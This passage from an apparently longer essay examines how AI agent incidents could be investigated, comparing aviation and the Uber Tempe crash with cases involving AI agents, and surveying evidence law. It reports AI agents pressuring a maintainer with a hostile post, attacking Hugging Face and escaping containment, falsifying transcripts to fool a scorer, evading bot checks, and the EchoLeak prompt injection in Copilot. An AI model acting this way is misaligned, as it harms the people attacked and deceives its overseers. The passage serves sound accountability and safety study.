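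An investigator at the clinic should therefore speak to patients early and ask "What happened on Thursday?" before mentioning an AI agent or a software fault. A saved text or a bus ticket can confirm details that a patient might misremember. Fading memory gives much less reason to doubt the harm itself than to doubt these details, since a patient who forgets what time she arrived will probably still remember that nobody was there.

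Hindsight causes a different mistake, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Once Leah's patients know that there are two Marshes, the manager's message looks careless, but a manager thinking only of Leon might not have noticed the ambiguity. A careless reader could make the same mistake with Shambaugh's account. He wrote that Matplotlib would not have accepted the agent's code anyway, because the maintainers decided that the speed-up was too fragile. They decided this after he had closed the proposal, so it can't have been a reason for closing it, and he didn't present it as one.

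Affected people are least reliable when they describe what an agent intended. If an officer had read the Philadelphia tip in July, they would naturally have concluded that a witness had come forward or that somebody was lying to the police. Both conclusions would have been wrong, because both assume that a person wrote the tip.

Shambaugh had better grounds for his view that the agent was trying to "shame" him into accepting its code. The agent had called its own post a counterattack and linked to it on the rejected proposal. But its listed next steps were to watch for his response, consider appealing to other maintainers, and document future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights", with no mention of shaming him. Those plans are consistent with a wish to pressure him, but also with acting out a personality that told it not to stand down. His reading is a reasonable hypothesis.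 Rerunning the agent without that instruction could test it, but would require the logs and settings of its anonymous operator.

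## How accident investigators handle conflicting accounts

Shambaugh was the victim, main witness and investigator of his own incident. Aviation investigations separate these roles, and aviation investigators have decades of experience with cases in which a pilot's account, a manufacturer's account and flight recorder data conflict. Road and rail investigators work in much the same way.

### The routine in aviation

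The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the international rules for investigating aviation accidents. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024) makes preventing accidents the only objective of an investigation, which is not meant to assign blame or liability. The country where the accident happened normally investigates, through an authority independent of its aviation regulator.

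Investigators first secure the evidence. IATA and IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by the international associations of airlines and pilots, lists a duty to protect the evidence and keep the aircraft in safe custody. Delay can destroy evidence, because a cockpit voice recorder works in a loop and will record over the accident if it keeps running.

Investigators then build one timeline from all the records. Each recorder has its own clock, so investigators align them using an event that two recorders captured. For example, when a pilot presses a button to speak on the radio, the voice recorder picks up the words and the flight data recorder logs the button press.

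Accident investigators interview witnesses separately, because people who discuss what they saw start to remember each other's evidence as their own. In a 2003 experiment by Fiona Gabbert and colleagues, pairs of people thought they had watched the same film of a crime, but each person had seen it from a different angle, with details the other could not see. After the pairs had talked, 71% of the participants reported remembering at least one detail that only their partner had seen.

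Next, investigators list the possible explanations and work out what traces each would have left. For example, an engine that was running at full power when it hit the ground has different damage from one that had already stopped. Investigators look for evidence that rules explanations out, which is a better test than how confident a witness sounds.

The final report presents the facts, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations separately, so a reader can accept the facts but reject the analysis. Before publication, investigators send a draft to the countries where the aircraft is registered and where its airline, designer and manufacturer are based. These countries have 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for more time. If investigators reject a comment, they should append it to the report.

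This procedure makes disagreements public but can't always resolve them. After EgyptAir flight 990 crashed into the Atlantic in 1999, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the crash to the relief first officer's control inputs, while Egypt's authorities argued for a mechanical fault. The NTSB said it had not determined why the officer made those inputs.

The people harmed have a smaller role. According to ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, a country with many citizens among the victims can send an expert to visit the scene, see the facts that investigators release and receive the final report. In March 2026 ICAO approved changes that stress communication with victims and their families and give guidance on investigations where the country in charge has a conflict of interest. The changes will apply from November 2028.

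### Letting the manufacturer help

The NTSB investigates about 2,500 accidents a year with about 400 employees, so it borrows expertise from the companies involved. NTSB's *The Party System* explains that the agency designates organisations such as a manufacturer, an airline or a union as parties, and their specialists work under its investigators. Lawyers can't take part. The parties check the factual reports for accuracy, but NTSB staff do the analysis and write the final report without them. Parties can submit their own proposed findings, which the agency publishes. The board then debates the report in public, and nobody from a party may speak to board members during the meeting.

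A company that doesn't write an investigation's conclusions can still affect them through the facts it supplies and the questions it helps investigators think of. Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000), in *Safety in the Skies*, judged that the system of involving companies in investigations usually works well, but that its conflicts of interest may jeopardise an investigation's integrity or appear to. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* reports that some experts wanted the agency to rely more on government laboratories and universities.

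The usual defence is that the parties watch one another. A former congressman who had overseen the NTSB told Salon (1999) that he could not recall a party ever withholding information, and he explained that each party has to convince the others. This check works only if at least one party knows enough to object and has a reason to.

Parties to an investigation do not always help investigators. After a Norfolk Southern train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, officials burned the vinyl chloride in five tank cars because they feared an explosion. *NTSB chair says Norfolk Southern tried to interfere with derailment probe* (Funk, Krisher and Orsagos, 2024) reports that a railroad contractor told investigators it had kept no records of the cars' temperatures. An employee's text messages showed that it had, but the NTSB took about two months to get them. Evidence that the cars were cooling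 undermined the case for the burn.

The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, called Norfolk Southern's conduct an "unprecedented and reprehensible" abuse of the party process. *NTSB chair rips Norfolk Southern's 'unprecedented and reprehensible' response to derailment probe*, in Trains, reports that she also accused the railroad of running its own inquiry on the side, against the rules. Norfolk Southern says it cooperated fully. As defenders of the party system would predict, the chemical's manufacturer contradicted the railroad when its experts testified that they had been certain no explosive reaction was under way. But only evidence from an employee's phone contradicted the contractor's account of the records.

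The system also excludes some of the people with the most reason to object. Slides on the National Academies website list plaintiffs, attorneys and insurers among those who can't be parties. The rule keeps lawsuits out of the investigation, but a company can have specialists taking part while the people suing it have none.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. A safety driver employed by Uber sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

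The first public account was based on video, which Tempe's police chief watched before saying that the collision would have been difficult to avoid. In it, Herzberg appears out of the dark about two seconds before impact. But according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), investigators who visited at the same hour found the road considerably better lit than it looked on camera. In a police test, an officer in the same car spotted a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet away. That figure is a maximum, because the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, but it shows how misleading the video was.

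The car's data and the cabin video together give this sequence. The times for the driver's gaze are approximate.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 mph | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Reclassifies her as an unknown object that isn't moving | Looking down |
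| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Classifies her as unknown again, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Classifies her as a bicycle in its path; holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
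| 0.2 | 41 mph | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Disengages as the driver takes over | Steers left |

The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Investigators needed Uber's data to explain why the car didn't stop, even though it detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each time the system reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never identified her steady path across the road. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. To avoid stopping for false alarms, they had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, and the system gave the driver no warning during that second. By the end of the delay, the car could not prevent the crash within its braking limit, and it was designed not to brake hard just to reduce the force of a collision.

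Investigators could partly check Uber's data. The Volvo's own control modules had also recorded the car's movements, and the two records agreed. But investigators had no second record of how Uber's software had classified Herzberg.

The driver told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet drivers used to report problems. Her account was plausible because Uber had recently cut the crew from two people to one and left the driver to do the reporting as well.

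Three other records contradicted her. The cabin video showed her putting a phone at the bottom of the centre console before the drive. She looked down there for 34% of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. The tablet's data showed that she had not used it for the last 19 minutes. Police also obtained streaming records, which showed that a television programme was playing on her account throughout the trip.

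None of these would have been enough alone. The phone was outside the camera's view, so the footage showed where she looked but not what she looked at, and a show can play without anyone watching. Her lawyers later argued that she had been reading work messages on her company phone while the show played on the other one. That conflicts with her original statement that the company phone was on the passenger seat, but the NTSB's records don't completely rule it out. The records do establish that she wasn't using the tablet or watching the road.

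Uber's records partly explain how this could go on unnoticed. The company banned phone use and had caught 18 drivers breaking the ban in the eleven months to February 2018. But it recorded only the video checks that found a violation, so it couldn't say how often it checked. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's videos before the crash.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own system was driving, partly because the two radars could interfere. Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo, a party to the investigation, had an interest in the result. The NTSB therefore also cited a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, in which the same model of Volvo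 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

The NTSB's finding that the driver was not impaired has weaker support, because nobody had tested her for alcohol or drugs. A police officer trained to recognise drug use had examined her at the scene and found no grounds for a test.

The timing changed slightly during the inquiry. KQED reported early figures that put the first detection about six seconds before impact and the decision that the car needed to brake 1.3 seconds before. These later became 5.6 and 1.2 seconds. NTSB's *Preliminary Report* warned at the start that its contents would be "supplemented or corrected". OpenAI and Anthropic could have said the same about their first accounts in July 2026 without delaying them.

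The NTSB's final report named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management, Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Yet it directed its six recommendations to Uber, regulators and an association of state motor vehicle agencies, not the driver. US law bars the use of such reports in civil suits for damages. Prosecutors, working separately, decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

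### Judging a decision after the outcome is known

Investigators know how the accident turned out, which exposes them to hindsight bias. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this bias in 1975. He asked people to read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who weren't told the result gave a British victory about a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57%.

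Knowing the outcome can also affect experts' judgments. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in a set of cases. Each case had two versions, identical except that the patient's injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share who rated the care appropriate by 31 percentage points.

NTSB board member Bruce Landsberg called the Tempe crash "predictable and avoidable". Hindsight can produce such judgements, but good evidence from before the crash supports this one. Uber already knew that its drivers used phones and was training them to expect people crossing outside crosswalks. Investigators can guard against hindsight bias by relying on what people wrote down or did before the harm.

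In *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, safety researcher Sidney Dekker tells investigators to ask why an action made sense to the person at the time, given their goals, their knowledge and what they were paying attention to. If an action seems senseless, the investigator probably hasn't yet understood the situation.

For the Tempe driver, that means considering what she had come to expect on that road. She had covered the route 73 times with the system driving, and it worked nearly all the time. People are poor at watching for rare failures, and the NTSB cites research showing that they get worse as the automation gets better. This suggests, without excusing her, that another driver might well have stopped watching too and that replacing her would have done little.

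Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, extends the question to everyone who had some control over the danger. In her method, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), investigators gather the facts, identify the hazard, and map the structure that was supposed to control it, including how each part got its information. For each part, they ask what it was responsible for and why it acted as it did. They then look for weaknesses in the whole structure, such as poor communication, and recommend changes. For Tempe, the middle of the analysis might look like this.

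| Part of the structure | Responsibility | Why it didn't control the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona's transport department | Overseeing tests on public roads | It had no application process, so it never assessed Uber's safety plans |
| Uber's managers | Making sure drivers watched the road | They had cabin video but rarely looked at it |
| The safety driver | Taking over in an emergency | She was looking down, and the only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact |
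| The driving system | Tracking hazards and braking | It discarded Herzberg's earlier positions and delayed braking |

This table and the NTSB's statement of probable cause rest on the same facts, but only the NTSB's statement singles out the driver. In 2009 Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel examined eight accident investigation manuals and described a principle they called "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". Every manual is based on some model of how accidents happen, and the causes that investigators find reflect that model. Investigators then tend to fix those causes and overlook others. The study covered manuals, not investigators at work, so it doesn't show how often a good investigator overcomes a bad manual. But the Tempe report fits the pattern, because an agency that has to state a "probable cause" will look for one. Lebow and colleagues had recommended a broader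 statement of causation 19 years before that report.

CAST has the opposite weakness. It can list so many inadequate controls that readers can't tell which mattered most. Requiring a probable link at each step, as the Australian bureau does, would help narrow the list.

### What transfers to AI agents

Much of this routine would work as easily for a booking system as for an aircraft. Investigators can preserve the logs, align their timestamps and publish facts separately from analysis. The party system would suit AI too, since few outsiders know a model as well as its developer. In the clinic's case, the developer, the booking company and the clinic would be useful parties. Because OpenAI both built and ran its agents, investigators there would need their own experts.

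Interviewing needs more adjustment. Investigators can ask a hundred copies of a model the same question with no risk that the copies confer. But the copies share the same training and therefore the same biases, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people.

Investigators of AI agents can also guard against hindsight in a way that crash investigators can't. An investigator could cut the clinic's transcript just before the first cancellation and mix it with 19 runs in which the agent also acted on a single search result but chose the right person. If reviewers who don't know the outcomes can't pick out the Marsh run, the agent's choice wasn't unusually careless, and the clinic should review its general practice of letting the agent act on one match.

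Robotics researchers have been adapting accident investigation since at least 2017, when Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box". Like a flight recorder, it would continuously store what the robot sensed and relevant data about its internal state. In a 2021 paper, Winfield, Jirotka and colleagues imagined an elderly woman whose care robot should call for help if she stops moving. A neighbour finds her collapsed on the floor and the robot wandering about, having called nobody. An investigator would need to know whether the robot failed to detect the fall, failed to make the call or caused the fall itself. The researchers planned to stage mock accidents, with volunteers as victims, witnesses and investigators, because a recorder is of little use until people have practised combining its data with testimony.

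The internal data from a robot that follows written rules can include which rule led to an action. A language model has no such list, so an ethical black box for the clinic's agent would be no better than a transcript at showing why it acted.

Ezell and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to apply these methods to agents. Their framework covers system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. The system factors are training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the software around the model. The contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information available. The categories can overlap, and Ezell and colleagues advise choosing the one that best points to a remedy.

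Its worked example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The system factor was that Copilot's filters didn't catch the instructions or the leak, and the contextual factor was that a stranger could put text in an inbox that Copilot read. The cognitive error may have been that Copilot mistook the hidden commands for the user's, or that it recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The public evidence fits both. Marking more clearly where each piece of text came from might address the first error, while changing how the model responds to commands it recognises as malicious might address the second.

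The criticism that Lundberg and colleagues made of the manuals also applies to the framework. It draws on an aviation scheme whose four levels include organisational influences and unsafe supervision, but neither has its own category among the framework's three. An investigator who used only those categories could describe OpenAI's model, task and tools thoroughly without asking why its on-call staff saw no need to stop the message-board run in June 2026. A fourth category for the people and organisations in charge would easily fix this.

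### When the explanation makes too much sense

Dekker's question is riskier to ask about an agent than about a person, because an agent's transcript often already contains a fluent answer. An investigator who is trying to see the situation from the agent's side may adopt that answer. Anthropic did something like this when it initially accepted Mythos 5's claim about a simulation, as did the AI analysts who took on the Hugging Face attackers' point of view.

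The Tempe inquiry faced the same danger with a human witness. Data from the tablet showed that the driver's story about it was false, but the story was coherent and sympathetic, and it was the kind of explanation that Dekker's rule encourages investigators to look for. It described a conscientious employee whose employer had given her two jobs that no one could do at once. If the NTSB had accepted it, Uber might have redesigned the tablet and left its drivers unsupervised.

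Investigators can ask why an action made sense, but they go wrong if they let the person or agent supply the only answer. They can first reconstruct the situation from the instructions and tool results alone, and write down several explanations before they read the agent's reasoning. They can then treat that reasoning as one more hypothesis and test it with reruns.

Dekker's rule also assumes that people generally come to work intending to do a good job. That is reasonable for pilots, who would die in their own crashes, but investigators cannot assume the same of a model, whose training may have taught it to finish a task at someone else's expense. "What made this action likely?" is a safer question to ask about an agent, because the answer can be a habit from training that never made sense.

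## Who holds the evidence and who can demand it

To rerun an agent or read its reasoning, investigators need the model or the transcript, which they usually have to get from a company whose own conduct is in question. The table shows what each party would typically have just after a harm, before anyone has signed an agreement or gone to court. "Configuration" means the instructions, permissions and settings that the agent ran with.

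| | Model | Transcripts | Raw reasoning | Configuration | Training data | Effects of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Partly | Yes, until deleted | Partly | Yes | Rarely |
| Operator | Can use it but usually not inspect it | Partly | Often only a summary | Yes | No | Partly |
| User | Can use it | What appeared on the screen | Often only a summary | Rarely | No | Partly |
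| Affected party | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, its own |
| Regulator | No | No | No | No | No | Complaints and company reports |
| Court | No | No | No | No | No | What the parties present |
| Independent investigator | No | No | No | No | No | Public traces |

Even the developer can't reconstruct most incidents alone. To rerun the clinic's agent, an investigator would need the model from the developer, the instructions from the clinic and the search result from the booking company. The clinic could try rerunning it itself, but only until the developer retired that version of the model.

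The last three rows are nearly empty because outsiders depend on a company's consent or on a legal power to compel it.

### The terms at OpenAI

OpenAI reached an agreement with METR and Redwood on 29 July 2026, and their three investigators began work at OpenAI's premises that evening. The visit was planned to last two days. After the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, it invited them back twice in August, bringing the total to six days.

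The agreement listed seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they tried to conceal what they did. OpenAI added one of the seven, on whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement left out three questions that METR had proposed for such investigations the day before: whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

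OpenAI also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the additional OpenAI systems that agents broke into after 13 July. The scope also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation.

Within those limits, the access was good. Wijk and colleagues received transcripts that OpenAI attested were unredacted, and they interviewed nine of its researchers in some depth. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems directly.

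They also couldn't query the unreleased model that had run about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't access it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the kind of rerun Anthropic used on Mythos 5. An obvious experiment would have been to tell the model that the scorer checked only the flag, and see whether it still attacked Hugging Face. Without the model, the dispute over the agents' main motive rests on what the agents wrote.

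OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. Citing intellectual property, it limited the published report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others. Their private report to OpenAI had contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts. The limit applied only to publication, and the investigators could read all the reasoning in the transcripts they had. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the unreleased model.

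The exact prompt is also missing from the public record. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's 37-page report left it out and that the company did not respond to a question about it. Wijk and colleagues summarize the prompt as telling the agent that it had to use one specified vulnerability and would fail if it used another method. But Anthropic's experiments showed that adding a single line can change what a model does, so a summary is a poor substitute for the exact wording.

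### Was it independent?

Some critics refused to call the investigation independent because OpenAI had chosen the questions, could delete passages, and could decline to invite METR back if it disliked the result. Common Dreams quotes a milder criticism from two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who wrote that as far as they knew, the only people to examine the incident "did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". In a September letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) accused OpenAI of limiting independent accountability and asked whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood could see.

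The investigators list the restrictions in their report, which largely answers the senator's question. They also concede part of the critics' case. They write that they were aware a bad experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They changed some of the emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. They took no payment beyond the computing credit, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it.

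A month later, Cotra (2026), one of the team, made a broader defence in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers don't have to rely on the investigators' judgement. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could tell a careful investigation from a friendly one. She thinks the Hugging Face report came fairly close to this, so that a careful reader's interpretation "is about as good as mine", although the team published neither its prompts nor its code.

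That defence works for the questions the report covers, because a reader who disagrees about the motive can study the excerpts and the counting method. It does not extend to questions that OpenAI excluded, and no reader can check whether the 30 excerpts are typical of the 1,300 transcripts.

I'd call it "independent analysis" only with the qualification that OpenAI supplied the evidence and drew the boundaries.

 

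The team contradicted OpenAI on the main motive, which an investigator controlled by OpenAI would probably not have done. But its remit did not cover the weeks in May and June when OpenAI's staff saw early warnings, and OpenAI's own report remains the main source on that period.

### Wider terms at Anthropic

METR's agreement with Anthropic over the four Claude incidents is broader. According to Anthropic, METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with its staff. The agreement runs for eight weeks, but the two can extend it, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. An investigator with those terms could examine whether the incidents are part of a pattern, which METR and Redwood could not do at OpenAI. Outsiders can't tell how the terms worked in practice until METR publishes.

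When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, the company could veto publication of their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a right to redact can matter even if the company never uses it, because reviewers who know about it may write more cautiously.

Anthropic has since announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and stated that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026), but these arrangements remain voluntary.

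### Investigating from outside

Some investigators gather evidence without any company's consent. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, looks for traces that agents leave on the public internet. Its *Incident Investigations* lists five cases from September and October 2026. In one, agents used public web services to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner, apparently to answer a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test for AI models. One agent split its code across 42 web addresses. In another case, what may have been agents used urlquery, a public service for scanning web addresses, to search historical newspapers in five archives.

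Transluce lists the model and operator as unknown in both cases. In a third case, it identified versions of MiniMax, GLM and Grok that tried to register with the EPA and get past checks meant to keep bots out. The evidence did not establish that any succeeded. Naming a model doesn't identify who ran it, particularly when anyone can download the model.

Public traces can show that something odd happened and give companies a reason to search their own logs, but they can't show what instructions an agent had. They also over-represent agents that used public services, so they are a poor basis for estimating how common such behaviour is.

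Hugging Face had the opposite problem in July. It had plenty of records but struggled to analyse them. It tried to use hosted AI models, which run on their developers' servers, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. Investigators have to show the model the attacker's commands, and safeguards can easily misclassify this as planning an attack. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

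Wijk and colleagues encountered the same kind of safeguard at OpenAI, which gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without it. They called this access crucial to their work. A victim in the first hours of an attack has no such arrangement and may not know which company to ask. Developers could reduce the problem by approving incident responders in advance.

### What the law can compel

Several laws can force a company to keep, report or hand over evidence. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

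| Legal route | Who can use it | What it can produce | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | European Commission | Incident reports, documents, access to the model | Duties since August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities | Logs and incident reports | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
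| EU Product Liability Directive | Injured people, through a court | Relevant evidence the defendant holds | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | Reports of critical safety incidents | Since January 2026 |
| US regulators' subpoenas | Agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Documents and testimony | Now |
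| US court discovery | Parties to a lawsuit | Documents, data and testimony | Now |

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are the most relevant to OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers of the most powerful models must record serious incidents and report them without undue delay. A code of practice that both companies have signed sets deadlines for a first report, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

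Whether these duties cover the Hugging Face attack is debatable. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and most of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased prototype. OpenAI has released GPT-5.6 Sol, so the Commission's strongest argument might concern the 5% of agents that ran on it.

The Act's logging rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which it defines mainly by their use. These systems must record events automatically, and the companies that supply and use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. After a serious incident, the supplier must investigate, and must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They will now apply first to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring,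 and later to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that only books physiotherapy appointments would probably fall outside both groups.

One of Leah's patients might get more evidence through data protection law. If the clinic were in the EU, she could ask for a copy of the personal data it held about her, and it would normally have a month to reply. She should receive the entries about her cancelled appointment, but she would have no right to the model or other patients' records.

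### Disclosure and presumptions in product liability

The new Product Liability Directive gives injured people more power to obtain evidence. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets.

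The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose required evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

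This would have helped Jo Hamilton, who could not explain Horizon's shortfall because other people held the error logs. But the directive covers only certain losses by individuals, including death, injury, damage to property and the destruction of personal data. Hugging Face could not use it to recover the cost of rebuilding its systems. The patient recovering from knee surgery might be able to claim under it if she could show that the missed session had injured her, but a patient who lost only a morning's wages could not. The directive also doesn't cover products already on the market. If the clinic's agent went on sale in 2025 and hasn't substantially changed since, it falls under the old directive, which has no equivalent disclosure rule.

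### California, Washington and the courts

SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, and most of its categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

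The agents that falsified their transcripts in July might fit that category, although their written reasoning was about fooling a scorer. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, but they can't expect to read a company's report. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries.

Federal regulators can demand much more. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. In such cases, the FTC mainly considers whether a company treated consumers unfairly or deceived them, so it may collect extensive evidence about an incident without publishing an explanation of why the agents acted as they did.

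Members of Congress have mostly sent letters. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack as part of a planned subcommittee investigation, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. Blumenthal's letter asked OpenAI to list every incident in which its agents had escaped containment. A company can decline to answer a letter, but a committee can follow it with a subpoena. Arnold and Llerena want a permanent federal body that could compel documents and testimony and examine the AI systems involved. They argue that no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise for AI that the NTSB has for transport.

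In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other through discovery, as long as the burden is proportionate to the case. It can also subpoena outsiders, so patients suing the clinic could seek records from the model's developer. Someone in Scott Shambaugh's position could sue an unnamed operator and ask the court to let them subpoena a hosting company for the operator's identity. This takes money and a legal claim strong enough to proceed, and the logs may be gone before discovery begins. A company must preserve evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, but it might not expect one from people who don't know that an agent harmed them.

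American federal courts treat missing data more leniently than the new EU directive does. If a company loses electronic records it should have kept, a judge can order measures to make up for the damage. But the judge can tell the jury to presume the records were unfavourable only after finding that the company meant to deprive the other side of them. Under the directive, a claimant can benefit from the presumption of a defect without proving intent.

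### The missing data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

In April 2019 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, had been reaching for a dropped phone.

The car sent Tesla video and other data about the crash within minutes, then deleted its own copy. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that Tesla said for years that it did not have key data. The plaintiffs then had a hacker examine the car's Autopilot computer, and he recovered data that included evidence that the upload had reached Tesla. The company later found its copy on its own servers. Its lawyers told the jury that it had handled the data clumsily but had not hidden it.

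Even with the data, the two sides disagreed about who was to blame. The plaintiffs used it to argue that the car had detected what lay ahead but had neither braked nor warned McGee. Tesla pointed out that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and argued that he alone was responsible. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

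A court order to disclose evidence is of little use if the company believes, or falsely claims, that it has none. The plaintiffs could challenge Tesla's answer because the car's computer had survived and they could examine it. Leah's patients have no such object, so if the developer told them it had deleted the transcript, they would need another record, such as the clinic's bill for using the model, even to show that the transcript had existed.

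### Privacy, security and trade secrets

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some of this evidence. A full transcript from the clinic would include twelve patients' names and perhaps their injuries. But a company can often remove names or disclose records under a confidentiality order. In the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, despite its objections about users' privacy, and a second judge upheld the order. Removing details is harder when they matter to the case, as the knee operation does here. Even so, the clinic could hardly cite patients' privacy to justify refusing a patient her own record.

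Security is a strong reason to withhold working attack code, live passwords and details of unfixed flaws. That reason is much weaker once the affected organisation has repaired the flaw and changed the passwords. Security is a reason to restrict publication rather than to keep the evidence from a qualified investigator, who may need the attack code to work out what the agent did.

Claims of trade secrecy are the hardest to assess, because outsiders can't judge the value of a secret they haven't seen. METR could publish the main conclusions of its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published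 a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

A British House of Commons committee asked for the full version. White (2026), Anthropic's head in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence.

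Byrne has the stronger case in that argument, at least in principle. Anthropic had already shown METR the material, so it accepts that some outsiders can see it safely. Anthropic could best respond that each further reader makes a leak more likely, and that a parliamentary committee is less used to guarding technical secrets than METR is. Those risks would more easily justify strict conditions, such as letting a few members read the report in a secure room, than a refusal. Byrne asked for a copy by 11 December.

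## How to weigh accounts that disagree

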